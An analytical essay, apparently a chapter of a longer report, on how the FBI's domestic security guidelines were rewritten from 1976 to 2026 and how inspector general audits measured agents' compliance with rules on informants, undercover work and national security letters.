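The Investigations Review Unit, which oversaw the investigations, also broke the timetable. It was short of staff and concentrated on organizations, and some full investigations of individuals continued for as long as 19 months without its review. The guidelines required the Justice Department's written approval for any full investigation to run past a year.

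### The complaint that the rules restrained too much

In May 1978 Webster said publicly that the FBI was "practically out of the domestic security field." By August 1982 it had 38 domestic security investigations, eight of them full investigations of organizations. Habicht (1982), in *Overview of FBI Guidelines, With Emphasis Upon the Levi "Domestic Security" Guidelines*, told the attorney general that the number of domestic security investigations had dropped from nearly 10,000 in 1975 to five, perhaps counting only full investigations. The memorandum recommended moving ahead with a review and noted that the guidelines were "purely Attorney General documents".

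The fullest statement of the complaint is the Senate Subcommittee on Security and Terrorism's *Impact of Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic Security Investigations* (1983), a report by the subcommittee's chairman that drew on hearings from 1982. It attributes most of the decline after March 1976 to the guidelines. Webster had mentioned other causes, including the repeal of a law on emergency detention in 1971 and the end of an official list of subversive organizations in 1974. The subcommittee answered that the FBI was still running thousands of investigations after both changes. It also calculated that the caseload fell by 87 percent in the months after the guidelines, compared with 77 percent over the preceding three years.

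The 87 percent fall is doubtful. It depends on the Senate table's figure of 626 investigations in September 1976, when GAO counted 1,433 pending matters. A matter is a unit of workload, and one case can generate several. The table and GAO both give 4,868 for March 1976, which GAO describes as matters, so the table's later figures may count cases instead. Its last entry, 102 in February 1978, fits this explanation because it is much closer to the 17 organizations and roughly 130 individuals under full investigation in October 1977 than to the 642 matters of June 1977. With GAO's September figure, the fall is 71 percent, and part of that followed the FBI's own stricter policy.

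The safety argument against the guidelines, which does not depend on these numbers, is that violent groups hide their plans, so agents who may not investigate without signs of violence will seldom see any. The subcommittee's main example was the robbery of a Brink's armored car in Rockland County, New York, in October 1981, in which three people died. Police arrested a member of the May 19th Communist Organization as she fled the scene. The group was an offshoot of the Prairie Fire Organizing Committee, which supported the Weather Underground, a group that had carried out bombings. The FBI had decided in 1978 not to open a separate case on May 19th because the two groups' memberships overlapped, and in 1979 it closed the Prairie Fire case for lack of any sign of criminal activity. The subcommittee concluded that an investigation could have prevented the deaths. That is possible, but an informant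 at the group's meetings might not have heard about a robbery that a few members were planning.

A former Secret Service agent told the hearings that two undercover FBI agents had provided the information that prevented the bombing of a California state senator's office in 1977. They had been in place since about 1972, four years before the guidelines. The case shows the value of long infiltration, but it is less clear that the guidelines would have prohibited it, since a group with a record of bombings could qualify for a full investigation.

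Despite these examples, the success rate was low. Only 10 of GAO's 319 cases produced useful information, meaning evidence for a criminal case, a warning of planned violence, or items intended for a crime. Two of the ten helped convict twelve people of bombings and other violence. In another, the FBI warned of a group's plan to seize a monument, but the group later occupied it anyway. The Bureau claimed results in 16 more cases, but the auditors questioned those claims, partly because separate criminal investigations had produced the results.

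The figure of 10 in 319 reflects the older, broader approach more than the new rules, because agents had opened many of the cases before April 1976 and the auditors counted results from any period. The Justice Department replied that preventing even one terrorist attack was worth the effort, and GAO acknowledged that nobody can easily measure what a preventive program deters.

The effect of the smaller caseload on safety depends on which cases disappeared. The FBI lost most of its cases but probably a smaller share of its warnings, because the lost cases were unlikely to be as useful as the rest. A stricter standard would first remove cases that began on weak evidence, and in GAO's earlier sample those cases seldom led to anyone of interest.

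The director of the Secret Service, which protects the President, testified in 1979 that it was getting only about 40 percent of the information it had once received from the FBI. Much of the earlier information had been of little use to it. The FBI had sent the Secret Service material in 78 of the cases on individuals that GAO sampled, but Secret Service field offices had kept files on six of the subjects, and its headquarters had records on 19. A Treasury official told the subcommittee that the service chiefly lacked reports on the plans and structure of radical and émigré groups, and that the reduced quantity was not in itself the main problem.

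Webster was milder than the other critics. He said that the guidelines had served the Bureau "reasonably well", but asked for longer time limits and permission to recruit informants earlier. He told senators in February 1982 that he had difficulty persuading agents to "work up to the level of our authority" when so many people had faced lawsuits and the threat of prosecution. In 1980 a federal court had convicted two former senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, over illegal break-ins during the hunt for the Weather Underground. President Ronald Reagan pardoned them the next year. If Webster was right, fear of the courts accounted for some of the restraint that the subcommittee attributed to the guidelines.

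One piece of evidence does suggest that the guidelines themselves had an effect. The FBI told the subcommittee that over the previous five years field offices had opened ten cases solely because someone had advocated violence, and that headquarters had ordered all ten closed as improper. Some agents still wanted to open such cases, but headquarters enforced the rule.

The subcommittee thought that agents should be able to open such cases and that domestic intelligence should inform the government about subversion, including legal and peaceful activity. Levi had meant to end that kind of monitoring, so the fall in the caseload, which the senators regarded as damage, was partly a success by his standard.

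### The warning about erosion

GAO approved of the new controls but doubted that they would last. By the end of August 1977 all three lawyers in the Investigations Review Unit had left without being replaced, and senior Justice Department lawyers were temporarily doing the work. The FBI, short of informants, planned to ask the attorney general to end its own stricter policy after little more than a year. A Justice Department committee was leaning toward letting agents direct informants at a group during a preliminary investigation if the group claimed credit for a crime. GAO urged Congress to write the purpose, scope and controls of domestic intelligence into law, warning that without a statute the guidelines could change whenever new officials took charge of them.

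## How the FBI's rules were rewritten, 1983 to 2026

Attorney General William French Smith replaced Levi's domestic security guidelines in March 1983, and his successors rewrote them in 2002 and 2008. The changes are clearest in the rules on predication, the facts agents must have before opening an investigation. Levi required specific facts for a full investigation, but since 2008 agents have been able to open an assessment, the lowest level of inquiry, without any such facts.

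The successive texts show how easily an attorney general can lower this threshold. They are a poor guide to what agents did, because the FBI has sometimes stayed well within its rules and sometimes gone far outside them.

| Date and author | What prompted the change | Facts needed to open an inquiry | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1976, Levi | Exposure of COINTELPRO | "Specific and articulable facts" pointing to violence and a federal crime for a full investigation; an allegation for a preliminary one | Headquarters for a full investigation, the field office for a preliminary one |
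| March 1983, Smith | Senate hearings after the Brink's robbery | Facts or circumstances that "reasonably indicate" a group pursuing political goals through violence and crime | Headquarters |
| November 1995, FBI instruction | Oklahoma City bombing | The same words, now read to cover groups that advocate violence and are able to carry it out | Headquarters |
| May 2002, John Ashcroft | September 11 attacks | None for visiting public places and events; the 1983 standard for a full investigation | Any agent for a visit, the head of a field office for a full investigation |
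| September 2008, Michael Mukasey | Overlapping sets of rules | An authorized purpose but no particular facts for an assessment; an allegation or other information for a preliminary investigation; an "articulable factual basis" for a full one | Whoever the FBI's own policy names, for an assessment |
| December 2025, Pam Bondi | Political violence, which the administration blamed on the left | No change to the guidelines | No change |

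### Why Congress never passed a charter

Under a statute, Congress rather than the attorney general would have set the threshold. The charter bill that the Senate considered in 1979 would also have let the FBI director fine agents up to $5,000 for willfully misusing informants or intrusive surveillance, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Testifying for the House version in 1980, Attorney General Civiletti called three years under the Levi guidelines "highly encouraging" and argued that the charter could therefore state general principles and leave the details to guidelines. This was reasonable drafting advice, but it weakened the case for passing a charter, because guidelines that worked well made a statute look unnecessary. The politics also changed when Republicans won the presidency and the Senate in November 1980. Two years later, senators were asking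 whether the guidelines restrained the FBI too much.

Much the same happened with undercover operations. In ABSCAM, a sting that became public in 1980, an FBI informant posed as the business agent of two invented Arab sheikhs and offered officials money for favors. The sting led to the convictions of a senator and six members of the House. Civiletti issued the first guidelines on undercover work in January 1981. A Senate committee still wanted a law, and in 1982 it proposed requiring agents to have probable cause before infiltrating a governmental, religious or news organization. It also asked the Justice Department to consult Congress at least 30 days before issuing or amending any guideline on undercover or criminal investigations. That would have made the guidelines harder to rewrite, which means a higher *K* in the earlier model. Congress then debated a bill, but FBI Director Webster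 objected to parts of it, arguing that the guidelines worked well, and it did not pass.

The inspector general's office found that throughout the history of the guidelines, attorneys general and FBI leaders cited the Bureau's adherence to them as the reason Congress should not legislate. A federal court later noted that Levi's December 1976 rules on informants had been partly an attempt to reduce the perceived need for a law.

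### Smith lowers the threshold, 1983

Smith spent eight months on his revision and consulted members of Congress. He replaced Levi's "specific and articulable facts" with facts or circumstances that "reasonably indicate" that two or more people are pursuing political or social goals through violence and crime. He said that violent groups had become more sophisticated and that FBI agents had shown they could follow rules. He also wanted terrorism cases to follow the standards used against organized crime, which he thought had worked. Webster called the changes "evolutionary". One leading member of Congress credited the old guidelines with curbing abuse and wanted careful public scrutiny of any retreat from them.

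It is not clear how far the threshold fell. According to the inspector general's office, the new "reasonable indication" standard required an objective factual basis but no specific facts indicating a past, current or impending violation. Yet *The Attorney General's Guidelines on General Crimes*, in the version that Attorney General Dick Thornburgh issued in March 1989 with the same standard, expressly requires such facts and calls a mere hunch insufficient. On that wording, the threshold was only modestly lower than under Levi's guidelines.

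The change in how the rules treated speech probably mattered more. Under Levi, headquarters had rejected cases that rested only on advocacy of violence. The 1989 text permits an investigation when statements advocate crime, unless there is clearly no prospect of harm. Smith also let agents keep a low-level watch on dormant groups that posed no immediate threat.

Some of Smith's changes restricted the FBI. He barred investigations based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, a ban that every later version has kept in some form. He required headquarters to approve undercover participation in a group if it might affect the members' free expression. He also refused the Senate subcommittee's request to drop the required link to crime, so agents still needed signs of both violence and lawbreaking. The 1989 text adds that speculation about violence at an otherwise peaceful demonstration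 is not enough to open a domestic security case.

### Practice moved without the text

For years the FBI interpreted the looser standard, "reasonable indication," as requiring evidence of an imminent violation of federal law, although the text did not. After a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people in April 1995, several lawmakers suggested rewriting the guidelines. FBI Director Louis Freeh told them that the existing text was adequate. He said he and Attorney General Janet Reno had already discussed reinterpreting it to give agents "not broader authority, but more confidence" in using the authority they had.

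On November 1, 1995, the FBI sent its field offices the new interpretation. Agents could now investigate domestic groups that advocated violence if the groups could commit violent acts that might break federal law. The wording of the guidelines did not change, so a reader comparing the 1989 and 1995 texts would miss the shift. Comparing the 1976 and 1983 texts might lead a reader to overestimate how much the FBI's practice had loosened at the time.

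Agents could also avoid the domestic guidelines by opening a case under the separate foreign counterintelligence guidelines, parts of which were classified. In 1981 the FBI began a criminal investigation of the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador (CISPES), a U.S.-based group that opposed President Reagan's policy in Central America. It closed the case in February 1982, but an informant kept claiming that the group was involved in terrorism. In March 1983 the Bureau opened an international terrorism investigation under the foreign counterintelligence guidelines, and headquarters told all field offices to treat each of about 180 chapters as a subject. The FBI closed this case in June 1985 without finding support for the informant's claims.

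The public learned of the investigation in 1988, after a civil liberties group obtained files under the Freedom of Information Act. The FBI's own inquiry then counted 31 violations of the guidelines, including investigations opened without adequate evidence. Director William Sessions told senators the Bureau should never have started the investigation, and he disciplined several agents. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no significant political bias, but it pointed out that federal law did not regulate most of the methods used, so internal discipline was normally the only penalty.

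### Where the rules became stricter

The rules on informants tightened while the threshold for opening cases fell. Levi's version had mentioned crimes by informants only in passing and left most decisions to the informants' handlers. In December 1980, after revelations about what some informants had done, Civiletti required written approval before an informant could take part in a crime. A field supervisor could approve ordinary offenses. If the act carried a significant risk of violence, corruption by senior officials or severe financial loss, the head of the field office had to approve it with the local federal prosecutor's agreement. Headquarters and the Justice Department had to be notified immediately of any such approval.

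The next major tightening came in January 2001, after a scandal in Boston. FBI agents there had exchanged presents with two gangsters who served as informants, James "Whitey" Bulger and Stephen Flemmi, and had told them that another informant had implicated them in a murder. That informant was shot dead soon afterwards. The relationship came out in court after the two men were indicted in 1995. A Justice Department working group spent two years writing new rules, which set up a committee of FBI and Justice Department officials to approve high-level and long-term informants, and barred agents from promising them immunity.

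Attorneys general thus responded to terrorist attacks by loosening the rules on opening cases, and to scandals by tightening the rules on informants and stings. Courts probably help explain the difference. A sting or an informant's crime can end in a prosecution or a lawsuit, where a judge and an opposing lawyer examine the evidence. By April 1982, ten undercover operations had led to 30 civil suits against the FBI or its employees. People whom agents merely look into seldom find out, so they have little chance to create a scandal.

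Agents did not always follow the stricter rules. After Civiletti issued his undercover guidelines, a House subcommittee examined Operation Corkscrew, a sting aimed at case-fixing in Cleveland's municipal court. The operation ran from 1977 to 1982 and produced no evidence worth prosecuting. The subcommittee found that agents had violated or ignored "virtually every one of the principal safeguards", or interpreted them so loosely that they had no effect. A review committee of FBI and Justice Department officials had received misleading information and had not challenged it.

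### Ashcroft drops the need for a lead, 2002

Attorney General John Ashcroft issued new guidelines on May 30, 2002, less than nine months after the September 11 attacks. The guidelines allowed agents to visit any place and attend any event open to the public without a lead, on the same terms as anyone else, to detect or prevent terrorism. Agents could search the internet in the same way. They could keep information from these visits only if it related to possible crime or terrorism.

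Ashcroft also let lower-ranking officials approve investigations. Under the 1989 text, only the director or a designated assistant director could authorize a domestic terrorism investigation, for up to 180 days at a time. Now the head of a field office could authorize one for a year. Field offices could also run preliminary inquiries for up to a year without headquarters' approval, which they had previously needed to go beyond 90 days.

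Ashcroft justified the change by pointing to failed prevention. He said the old rules had kept agents from doing what any citizen could do, such as browsing websites or walking into a public meeting, unless someone had first brought them evidence of a crime. The 1989 text only partly supports him. Agents were expected to have an allegation or other information before opening an inquiry. But once they had it, they could watch anyone without a supervisor's approval, and the text expressly left them free to collect publicly available information within the limits of the Privacy Act. The FBI's strict reading of its own rules may have held agents back more than the wording did.

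Critics replied that the FBI had needed better analysis more than it needed more authority. An agent in Phoenix had warned headquarters in July 2001 about extremists training at American flight schools, and nobody had acted on it. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, complained that the Justice Department had not consulted Congress. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (Defending Rights & Dissent, 2026) describes warnings that the change could revive the kind of surveillance the FBI had carried out against Martin Luther King Jr. The New York police modeled their own rules on the 2002 text.

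### Mukasey creates the assessment, 2008

On September 29, 2008, Attorney General Michael Mukasey signed the guidelines now in force. They merged five sets of rules, including those for ordinary crimes and those for national security. The Justice Department justified the merger by arguing that, under the separate rules, what an agent could do depended on how the case was labeled. An agent looking into a possible threat might be free to follow someone in the street if the case was labeled "crime" but not if it was labeled "national security", even when the facts were the same. The CISPES case illustrates the opposite danger, that agents will choose whichever label gives them more freedom, which they cannot do under a single set of rules.

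Mukasey could have merged the rules at the stricter level. For assessments he chose a level below either of the old ones in some respects. An assessment requires, in the words of the guidelines, "an authorized purpose but not any particular factual predication". The purpose can be to detect or prevent crimes or threats to national security. In pursuing it, agents may:

- search public and government records;
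- interview people;
- recruit and use informants;
- watch someone in public without a court order;
- obtain a telephone subscriber's name with a grand jury subpoena.

Levi had not let agents place informants in a group, even during a preliminary investigation. The current guidelines do not generally require approval for assessments and leave any such requirement to FBI policy.

Four Democratic senators had objected to the draft in August 2008, fearing that agents might single out an innocent American partly because of race, religion or political speech. Mukasey kept the clause against investigations based solely on protected activity, but the senators were worried about cases in which such activity is one reason among several. Defending Rights & Dissent makes the same point about the word "solely". The Bureau answers that it investigates violence, not speech. Christopher Wray, its director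 from 2017 to 2025, repeatedly told critics that its investigations were "properly predicated". That reply cannot apply to assessments, because they need no predication. Agents opened about 127,000 assessments from 2018 to 2024, according to GAO.

The Justice Department's *The Richmond Domain Perspective Report* (2026) shows how low the threshold can be in practice. The Trump administration set up the group behind it to look for misconduct under the previous administration, so the choice of case is political, but the report draws on FBI emails and files. In 2022 the Richmond field office was investigating a man who had built Molotov cocktails and urged others to murder minorities and police. He had been attending a traditionalist Catholic chapel, whose priest told the FBI that the man was not a member and had "crazy views about race".

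On January 5, 2023, the office opened an assessment to find out whether the priest was recruiting or radicalizing the man. It cited the priest's post at the chapel and his uncle's leading role in a breakaway Catholic group. A foreign police agency had described the wider movement as mixing Catholicism with Nazi ideas. Analysts compared the priest's travel with his uncle's and found no sign that they had traveled together. Around January 9 the FBI obtained the uncle's flight and credit card details, and on January 20 it opened an assessment on him too, citing his public sermons and speeches. Neither fact cited for the first assessment was an allegation of violence, which a preliminary investigation would have required under the Levi guidelines. A later FBI review faulted an intelligence memo that grew out of this work for suggesting, without evidence, that religious and extremist views aligned.

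### The Guide, a second layer of rules

The 2008 guidelines leave much to FBI policy, so many of the working limits are in a manual, the *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide*, first issued in December 2008. It sets standards for opening and approving assessments, limits how long they may last and lists the methods agents may not use in them. In places it is stricter than the attorney general's guidelines, for example in requiring extra review when an assessment involves a religious or political organization or the news media.

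The Bureau writes the Guide itself, so it can revise these limits without new guidelines from the attorney general. A 2011 edition let agents search commercial and police databases for information about a person without opening an assessment, so they did not have to record why. The Bureau called its changes fine-tuning. Civil liberties groups objected that the lack of a record would make misuse harder to find. Another edition followed in November 2015. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* (2016) replaced it within four months and changed again that September. A later edition, which officials wrote during Trump's first term and revised under President Joe Biden, is 906 pages long, according to The Washington Times (2023). The attorney general's guidelines did not change during this time.

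No 2026 revision of either document appears to be public. That is weak evidence that the rules have stayed the same, because the FBI decides when to release the Guide and what to black out. In *The FBI Built Secret AI “Election” Investigation Rules* (2026), Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute maintains that the Bureau has also written secret rules for investigations involving AI and elections. He asks Congress to obtain them with the "triggers" unredacted, but allows that the FBI may have good answers. If the triggers are the conditions for opening a case, the public cannot see what allows the FBI to open one under these rules.

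### The Bondi memo, December 2025

Attorney General Pam Bondi changed the FBI's priorities without amending the guidelines. In September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. Bondi's memo of December 4, which soon leaked, told prosecutors and law enforcement how to carry out the policy. Brzozowski (2025) writes in *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* that the memo starts from the statutory definition of domestic terrorism, which covers acts dangerous to human life, but concentrates on "Antifa aligned extremists". Antifa, short for anti-fascist, is a loose label for militant left-wing activism. Bondi listed extreme views on immigration, "radical gender ideology" and anti-American sentiment among the drivers of violence.

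Bondi ordered officials to compile lists of domestic terrorism organizations and Antifa-aligned entities, open a tip line that offers rewards, and prepare a national intelligence report on Antifa's cells and funders. She directed grant money to state and local work on the same threat. A footnote states that the department does not investigate people solely for activity that the First Amendment protects.

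Thomas Brzozowski, who was the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism for ten years, is a critic of the memo. He accepts that the footnote is technically accurate, but argues that agents respond to what headquarters measures and funds, so a supervisor who will have to answer questions about Antifa cases has a reason to find some. He also argues that lists based on "ideological indicia" invite agents to keep records of people's beliefs, although the guidelines tie investigations to facts about crimes or threats. He thinks this can happen without anyone breaking the law. The government's position is that it is pursuing violence, and nothing in the footnote contradicts the guidelines.

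The 2008 threshold strengthens Brzozowski's case. If agents had to show specific facts, they could object to an order from Washington by saying that there were none. It is harder to object when they need only an authorized purpose, because the attorney general's list of priorities helps to supply one. The main remaining limit is then the clause on protected speech, and how much it restrains agents depends on how they and their supervisors read "solely".

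Attorneys general can loosen their other internal rules just as quickly. In October 2026, under Bondi's successor Todd Blanche, the Justice Department issued a memo relaxing the limits on political activity by senior appointees, including the attorney general (CBS News, *AG Blanche, other high-level DOJ appointees can take part in political campaigns*).

### The Fields disclosure, October 2026

A former FBI supervisor alleges that leaders had overridden the speech clause months before the Bondi memo. Jill Fields, a lawyer by training, supervised intelligence analysts in the Bureau's Los Angeles office. Her lawyers sent her complaint, the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), to two senators on October 5. She says a colleague told her privately in late January or early February 2025 that Emil Bove, then the acting deputy attorney general,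 had ordered the head of the Los Angeles office to open an investigation into anyone protesting against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) at federal buildings. She says she heard of no evidence of a crime.

Her other main allegation concerns a protest that February in Alhambra, near Los Angeles, where people used bullhorns to warn neighbors that immigration officers were present. According to the complaint, as reported in CNN's *Whistleblower says Trump demanded FBI probe into protesters over a TikTok* (2026), Trump saw a TikTok video of the protest and wanted the protesters investigated and arrested. Fields says that FBI Director Kash Patel passed this on to senior officials, and that a squad received orders to run checks on two to four people before it had any evidence of a crime.

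Fields had described the episode earlier, in KQED's *With Rare Candor, FBI Employees Sound Alarms about Kash Patel’s Leadership* (2026). Her analysts offered a "pre-assessment" of database checks but would not support opening a case. Investigators watched the full video, concluded that the First Amendment protected what it showed, and decided against a case. Their superiors told them to open one anyway. Fields said that when she refused to take part, she was told she could be fired now, or in four years when a new administration reviewed constitutional violations. She answered, "Fire me today." She lost her team in April and resigned in May.

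The White House called the allegations false and said that the First Amendment does not protect rioting or assaults on officers. A Justice Department spokesperson told CNN that the department upholds free speech and has a duty to investigate conspiracies to impede federal officers. Senator Alex Padilla has asked Patel and Blanche how many investigations of protesters are open and whether the president directed others.

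The public evidence comes mostly from Fields, and some of it is second-hand, as with the Bove order. If she is right, the rule affected conduct for a time by giving the investigators a reason to decline and her a reason to refuse, but it did not stop superiors who were determined to have a case. Fields also says that during the wider immigration campaign, supervisors encouraged staff not to put things in writing and gave many instructions face to face. Neither official statement, as CNN quoted them, addressed that claim. If it is true, an auditor could later find files for an inquiry opened in proper form, with no record of the order behind it.

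## Inspector general audits of FBI files

Most of what the public knows about how well FBI agents follow their rules comes from auditors who read the Bureau's files. The broadest of these audits, published by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General in 2005, found at least one violation in 87 percent of the informant files it examined, but authorization errors in only 12 percent of the undercover operations. The same attorney general had signed the informant and undercover rules on the same day. The gap seems to have had more to do with supervision and administrative support than with the strictness of the rules.

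### How a file audit works

Auditors first need access to the files. The inspector general's staff read the FBI's case files, whereas GAO in the 1970s had to work largely from summaries that FBI agents wrote.

If auditors choose files at random, they can apply the result to all the files, within a margin of error. For a rate of 87 percent in 120 files, the margin would be about six percentage points. The inspector general instead used a judgmental sample, picking offices and types of file to cover a range of work, and warned that the rate for all FBI informant files might differ.

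Next, the auditors turn the rules into a checklist. The 2005 checklist for larger undercover operations had more than 75 items. Auditors rarely notice breaches of rules that are not on the list.

Finally, the audits count errors, and the share of files with at least one error depends on the number of requirements as well as on how often agents comply. If agents meet each requirement 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, 41 percent of files will contain an error when there are five requirements, and 88 percent will when there are 20. A figure like 87 percent could therefore occur even if agents met each requirement nine times out of ten. In this case agents did much worse on some requirements, failing them in more than half of the files where those requirements applied.

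### The 2005 review

The inspector general's office checked whether agents were following the four sets of guidelines that Attorney General Ashcroft had revised in May 2002. Its staff surveyed FBI lawyers, the agents who coordinated informant and undercover work, and federal prosecutors. Between May and August 2004 they visited 12 of the 56 field offices (six of the largest, four medium-sized and two smaller) and examined nearly 400 files. They also reviewed 46 preliminary inquiries.

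| Type of file | Number examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 120 | 104 files (87 percent) had at least one violation |
| Undercover operations | 83 | 10 (12 percent) had authorization errors; 17 had documentation errors |
| Ordinary criminal investigations | 72 | 71 stated a proper basis for opening the case |
| Secret recordings made with one speaker's consent | 103 | About 90 percent complied; in 9 percent, agents recorded before a supervisor approved |
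| Preliminary inquiries | 46 | 45 stated a basis for opening, but approval papers were missing in 20 of the 32 instances that called for them |

Only one criminal investigation lacked a stated basis, and later entries showed that the agents had had good reason to open it. Judged by its files, the FBI did very well on the question that mattered most to Levi, whether agents had grounds before they started. It did much worse at controlling how long inquiries lasted. Ten of the 19 preliminary inquiries that ran past the initial 180 days lacked the paperwork to extend, close or convert them. GAO had found the same weakness in the 1970s.

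### What went wrong with informants

Attorney General Reno had tightened the informant rules in January 2001 after the Boston scandal. Ashcroft left the requirements that the auditors tested essentially unchanged, so agents had more than three years to learn them. The inspector general's office broke the errors down by requirement.

| Requirement | Files it applied to | Files that fell short |
|---|---|---|
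| Assess the person's suitability before registration | 44 | 15 (34 percent) |
| Explain the limits on what an informant may do, at registration and every year | 120 | 59 (49 percent) |
| Reassess suitability at least once a year | 96 | 74 (77 percent) |
| Follow the rules for authorizing an informant to take part in a crime | 25 | 15 (60 percent) |
| Have the head of the field office tell the chief local prosecutor about crimes that nobody had authorized | 5 | 5 (100 percent) |
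| Notify the informant and record the reasons when the relationship ends | 46 | 17 (37 percent) |

Some of these errors were clerical. When agents gave the yearly instructions late, the average delay was 72 days, and an informant who had heard them the year before probably still knew the rules. Others defeated the purpose of the requirement. In five files, supervisors approved an informant's crimes retroactively, 17 to 63 days after the approved period began. In another case, a field office treated a conspiracy to commit robbery as a minor offense, so the federal prosecutor never had to approve it. Some authorizations were so broad that they covered almost anything a drug dealer might do.

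The FBI's Criminal Investigative Division reviewed the same files and reached similar conclusions. In a November 2004 memorandum to all field offices, it warned against giving informants a "blank check" to take part in crimes. It also reported that agents had backdated some of the required warnings to informants, which made it look as if they had followed the rules. The division discovered this only because it went back to the files.

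Prosecutors were supposed to act as a check on the FBI, but they missed violations that the auditors found. The inspector general surveyed the criminal division heads in all 93 federal prosecutors' offices, and 91 replied. None knew of a case since May 2002 in which the FBI had failed to get a prosecutor's approval for an informant's more serious crimes. The auditors found two such cases in a sample of 120 files. The prosecutors had probably answered honestly, since they could not know when agents had failed to ask them.

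### Why undercover operations did better

The 87 percent figure counts informant files with any violation, while the 12 percent figure counts only undercover operations with authorization errors. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance* separately lists documentation errors in 17 undercover operations. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 20 and 33 percent of the operations had either kind of error, which is still less than half the informant rate.

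Undercover work was also easier to supervise. Many large field offices ran only a few operations at a time, and some ran none. An active unit at headquarters kept a central database of operations and visited field offices to check on them. It also gave agents standard forms, an up-to-date field guide and a website with answers to common questions. A joint committee of FBI and Justice Department officials reviewed the most sensitive proposals.

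Agents who handled informants had no national forms or field guide. They used forms passed down by colleagues, called "ponies". At six of the 12 offices, these forms left out at least one required question about a new informant's suitability. Two offices did not do the yearly reassessments. The current guidelines were on one internal website, but another had an outdated version.

Agents blamed the rules, and 93 percent of the agents who coordinated the informant program in field offices said excessive paperwork was among the complaints they heard most often. Yet ten of the 12 office heads interviewed called the guidelines workable, and the inspector general's office agreed. One office head said the staff "spoon-fed" agents on compliance, but every informant file the auditors examined there had at least one violation, so better support alone was not enough to ensure compliance.

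Differences between offices suggest that close supervision and penalties were also missing. The FBI's inspectors found errors in 31 percent of Kansas City's informant files before 2002 and in 4 percent afterwards. The coordinator there read every file twice a year and sent agents weekly reminders, and managers reviewed files themselves. In St. Louis, the error rate went from 60 percent to 59 percent. In San Francisco, it was above 50 percent at three successive inspections, and agents and supervisors had often ignored the coordinator's reminders. In the offices with serious problems, managers' performance reviews did not mention them. The penalty for breaking the rules, *s* in the earlier model, was close to zero, and the Criminal Investigative Division itself found no accountability for noncompliance.

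This evidence comes from comparing offices, not from an experiment, and the offices may have differed in other ways. But they all had the same rules, so the wording cannot explain why Kansas City improved and St. Louis did not.

### When the FBI inspected itself

The FBI's Inspection Division visited each field office about every three years. Between May 2002 and October 2004 it read 3,434 informant files in 41 offices and found violations in about 34 percent, less than half the inspector general's rate. Part of the gap may come from the inspector general's sample, which deliberately included long-term informants and informants with permission to commit crimes. But the inspectors' checklist was also shorter. For three and a half years after yearly reassessments of informants became a written requirement, the checklist left them out, and the inspector general's staff found more failures on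 that requirement than on any other.

The inspector general's office thought that the gap in the checklist had contributed to the high failure rate, and quoted a former chief inspector as saying that "people do what they are measured by." If so, an audit changes conduct partly through its checklist, and agents may neglect whatever the checklist leaves out.

The inspectors also gave every error the same weight, so a missing photograph counted as much as a failure to get permission for a crime. To show the effect, the inspector general's staff scored several offices by the seriousness of their errors, with higher scores being worse. San Diego had errors in 58 percent of its files and Jacksonville in 53 percent, but San Diego's score was about half Jacksonville's, 11.8 against 24.0, because most of its errors were minor. Later audits have had the same problem. Lovelace reported in The Washington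 Times that an internal FBI audit of law-breaking authorized by the Bureau found 77 failures to document warnings and only five errors involving unauthorized crimes.

The FBI's San Francisco office shows the weakness of self-assessment. In 2002 it inspected its own informant program, found errors in nearly 49 percent of the files, and still reported that it was in "substantial compliance". The next year, headquarters inspectors found errors in 56 percent.

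### Visits that left no record

The auditors could say almost nothing about the most controversial change of 2002, which let agents visit public places and events without a lead. They asked the 12 field offices for written procedures on these visits and received none. They also found no form for recording a visit. The FBI encouraged agents to get a supervisor's approval but did not require it.

Some of the records were missing because the privacy rule barred agents from keeping most information from these visits. FBI lawyers said agents could still record that a visit had taken place, but those notes went into a "zero file", a paper folder of miscellaneous items in date order that was hard to search. By limiting what the FBI kept about innocent people, the rule also made it harder to check whether agents had been watching them.

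The limited evidence on agents' use of the new authority conflicts. In 2003 the Justice Department told Congress that an informal survey of 45 field offices had found only one mosque visit under the authority, and agents told the auditors that they rarely had time for such visits. But 51 of the 79 field office lawyers who answered the auditors' survey said that agents had consulted them about attending public events without a lead. FBI Director Robert Mueller said he had been prepared to make agents notify headquarters of each visit, but the computer system that would have made this easy was never ready. The inspector general drew no conclusion about how often agents used the authority or whether they obeyed its limits.

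### National security letters

In 2007 the inspector general examined national security letters, which let FBI officials demand customer records from telephone companies, banks and credit agencies without a judge's approval. From 2003 to 2005 the FBI made more than 140,000 such requests, and its staff reported only 26 possible violations to headquarters. The auditors read just 77 case files in four field offices and found 22 unreported possible violations in 17 of them. The FBI's database of letters was also incomplete, so the totals it had given Congress were too low.

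The worst finding was that headquarters staff had sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which were not national security letters. They claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow, but often there was no emergency and nobody had asked for a subpoena. Investigators could count these letters because the FBI had sent them to outside companies. They had more trouble with requests made by email, by telephone or on sticky notes, which the inspector general described in a later report.

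A 2008 follow-up tested how well the FBI could audit itself. The inspector general's staff reread some of the files from a sample that the Bureau's inspectors had reviewed, and found about three times as many violations. By 2014 the inspector general was reporting substantial improvement. The FBI had by then built a system that, like the standard forms for undercover work, made the rules easier to follow. It would not produce a letter until an agent had filled in the required fields and the right people had approved it.

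### Applications to wiretap Americans

In 2001, the FBI adopted the Woods procedures, named for the lawyer who drafted them, after finding errors in its applications to the secret court that approves national security wiretaps. This internal rule requires agents to keep a supporting document on file for every factual statement in an application.

In December 2019 the inspector general reported on four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. In some cases, agents had not passed on evidence in Page's favor. The inspector general found that the FBI had enough grounds to open the wider investigation, and found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced that decision. However, the inspector general did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors.

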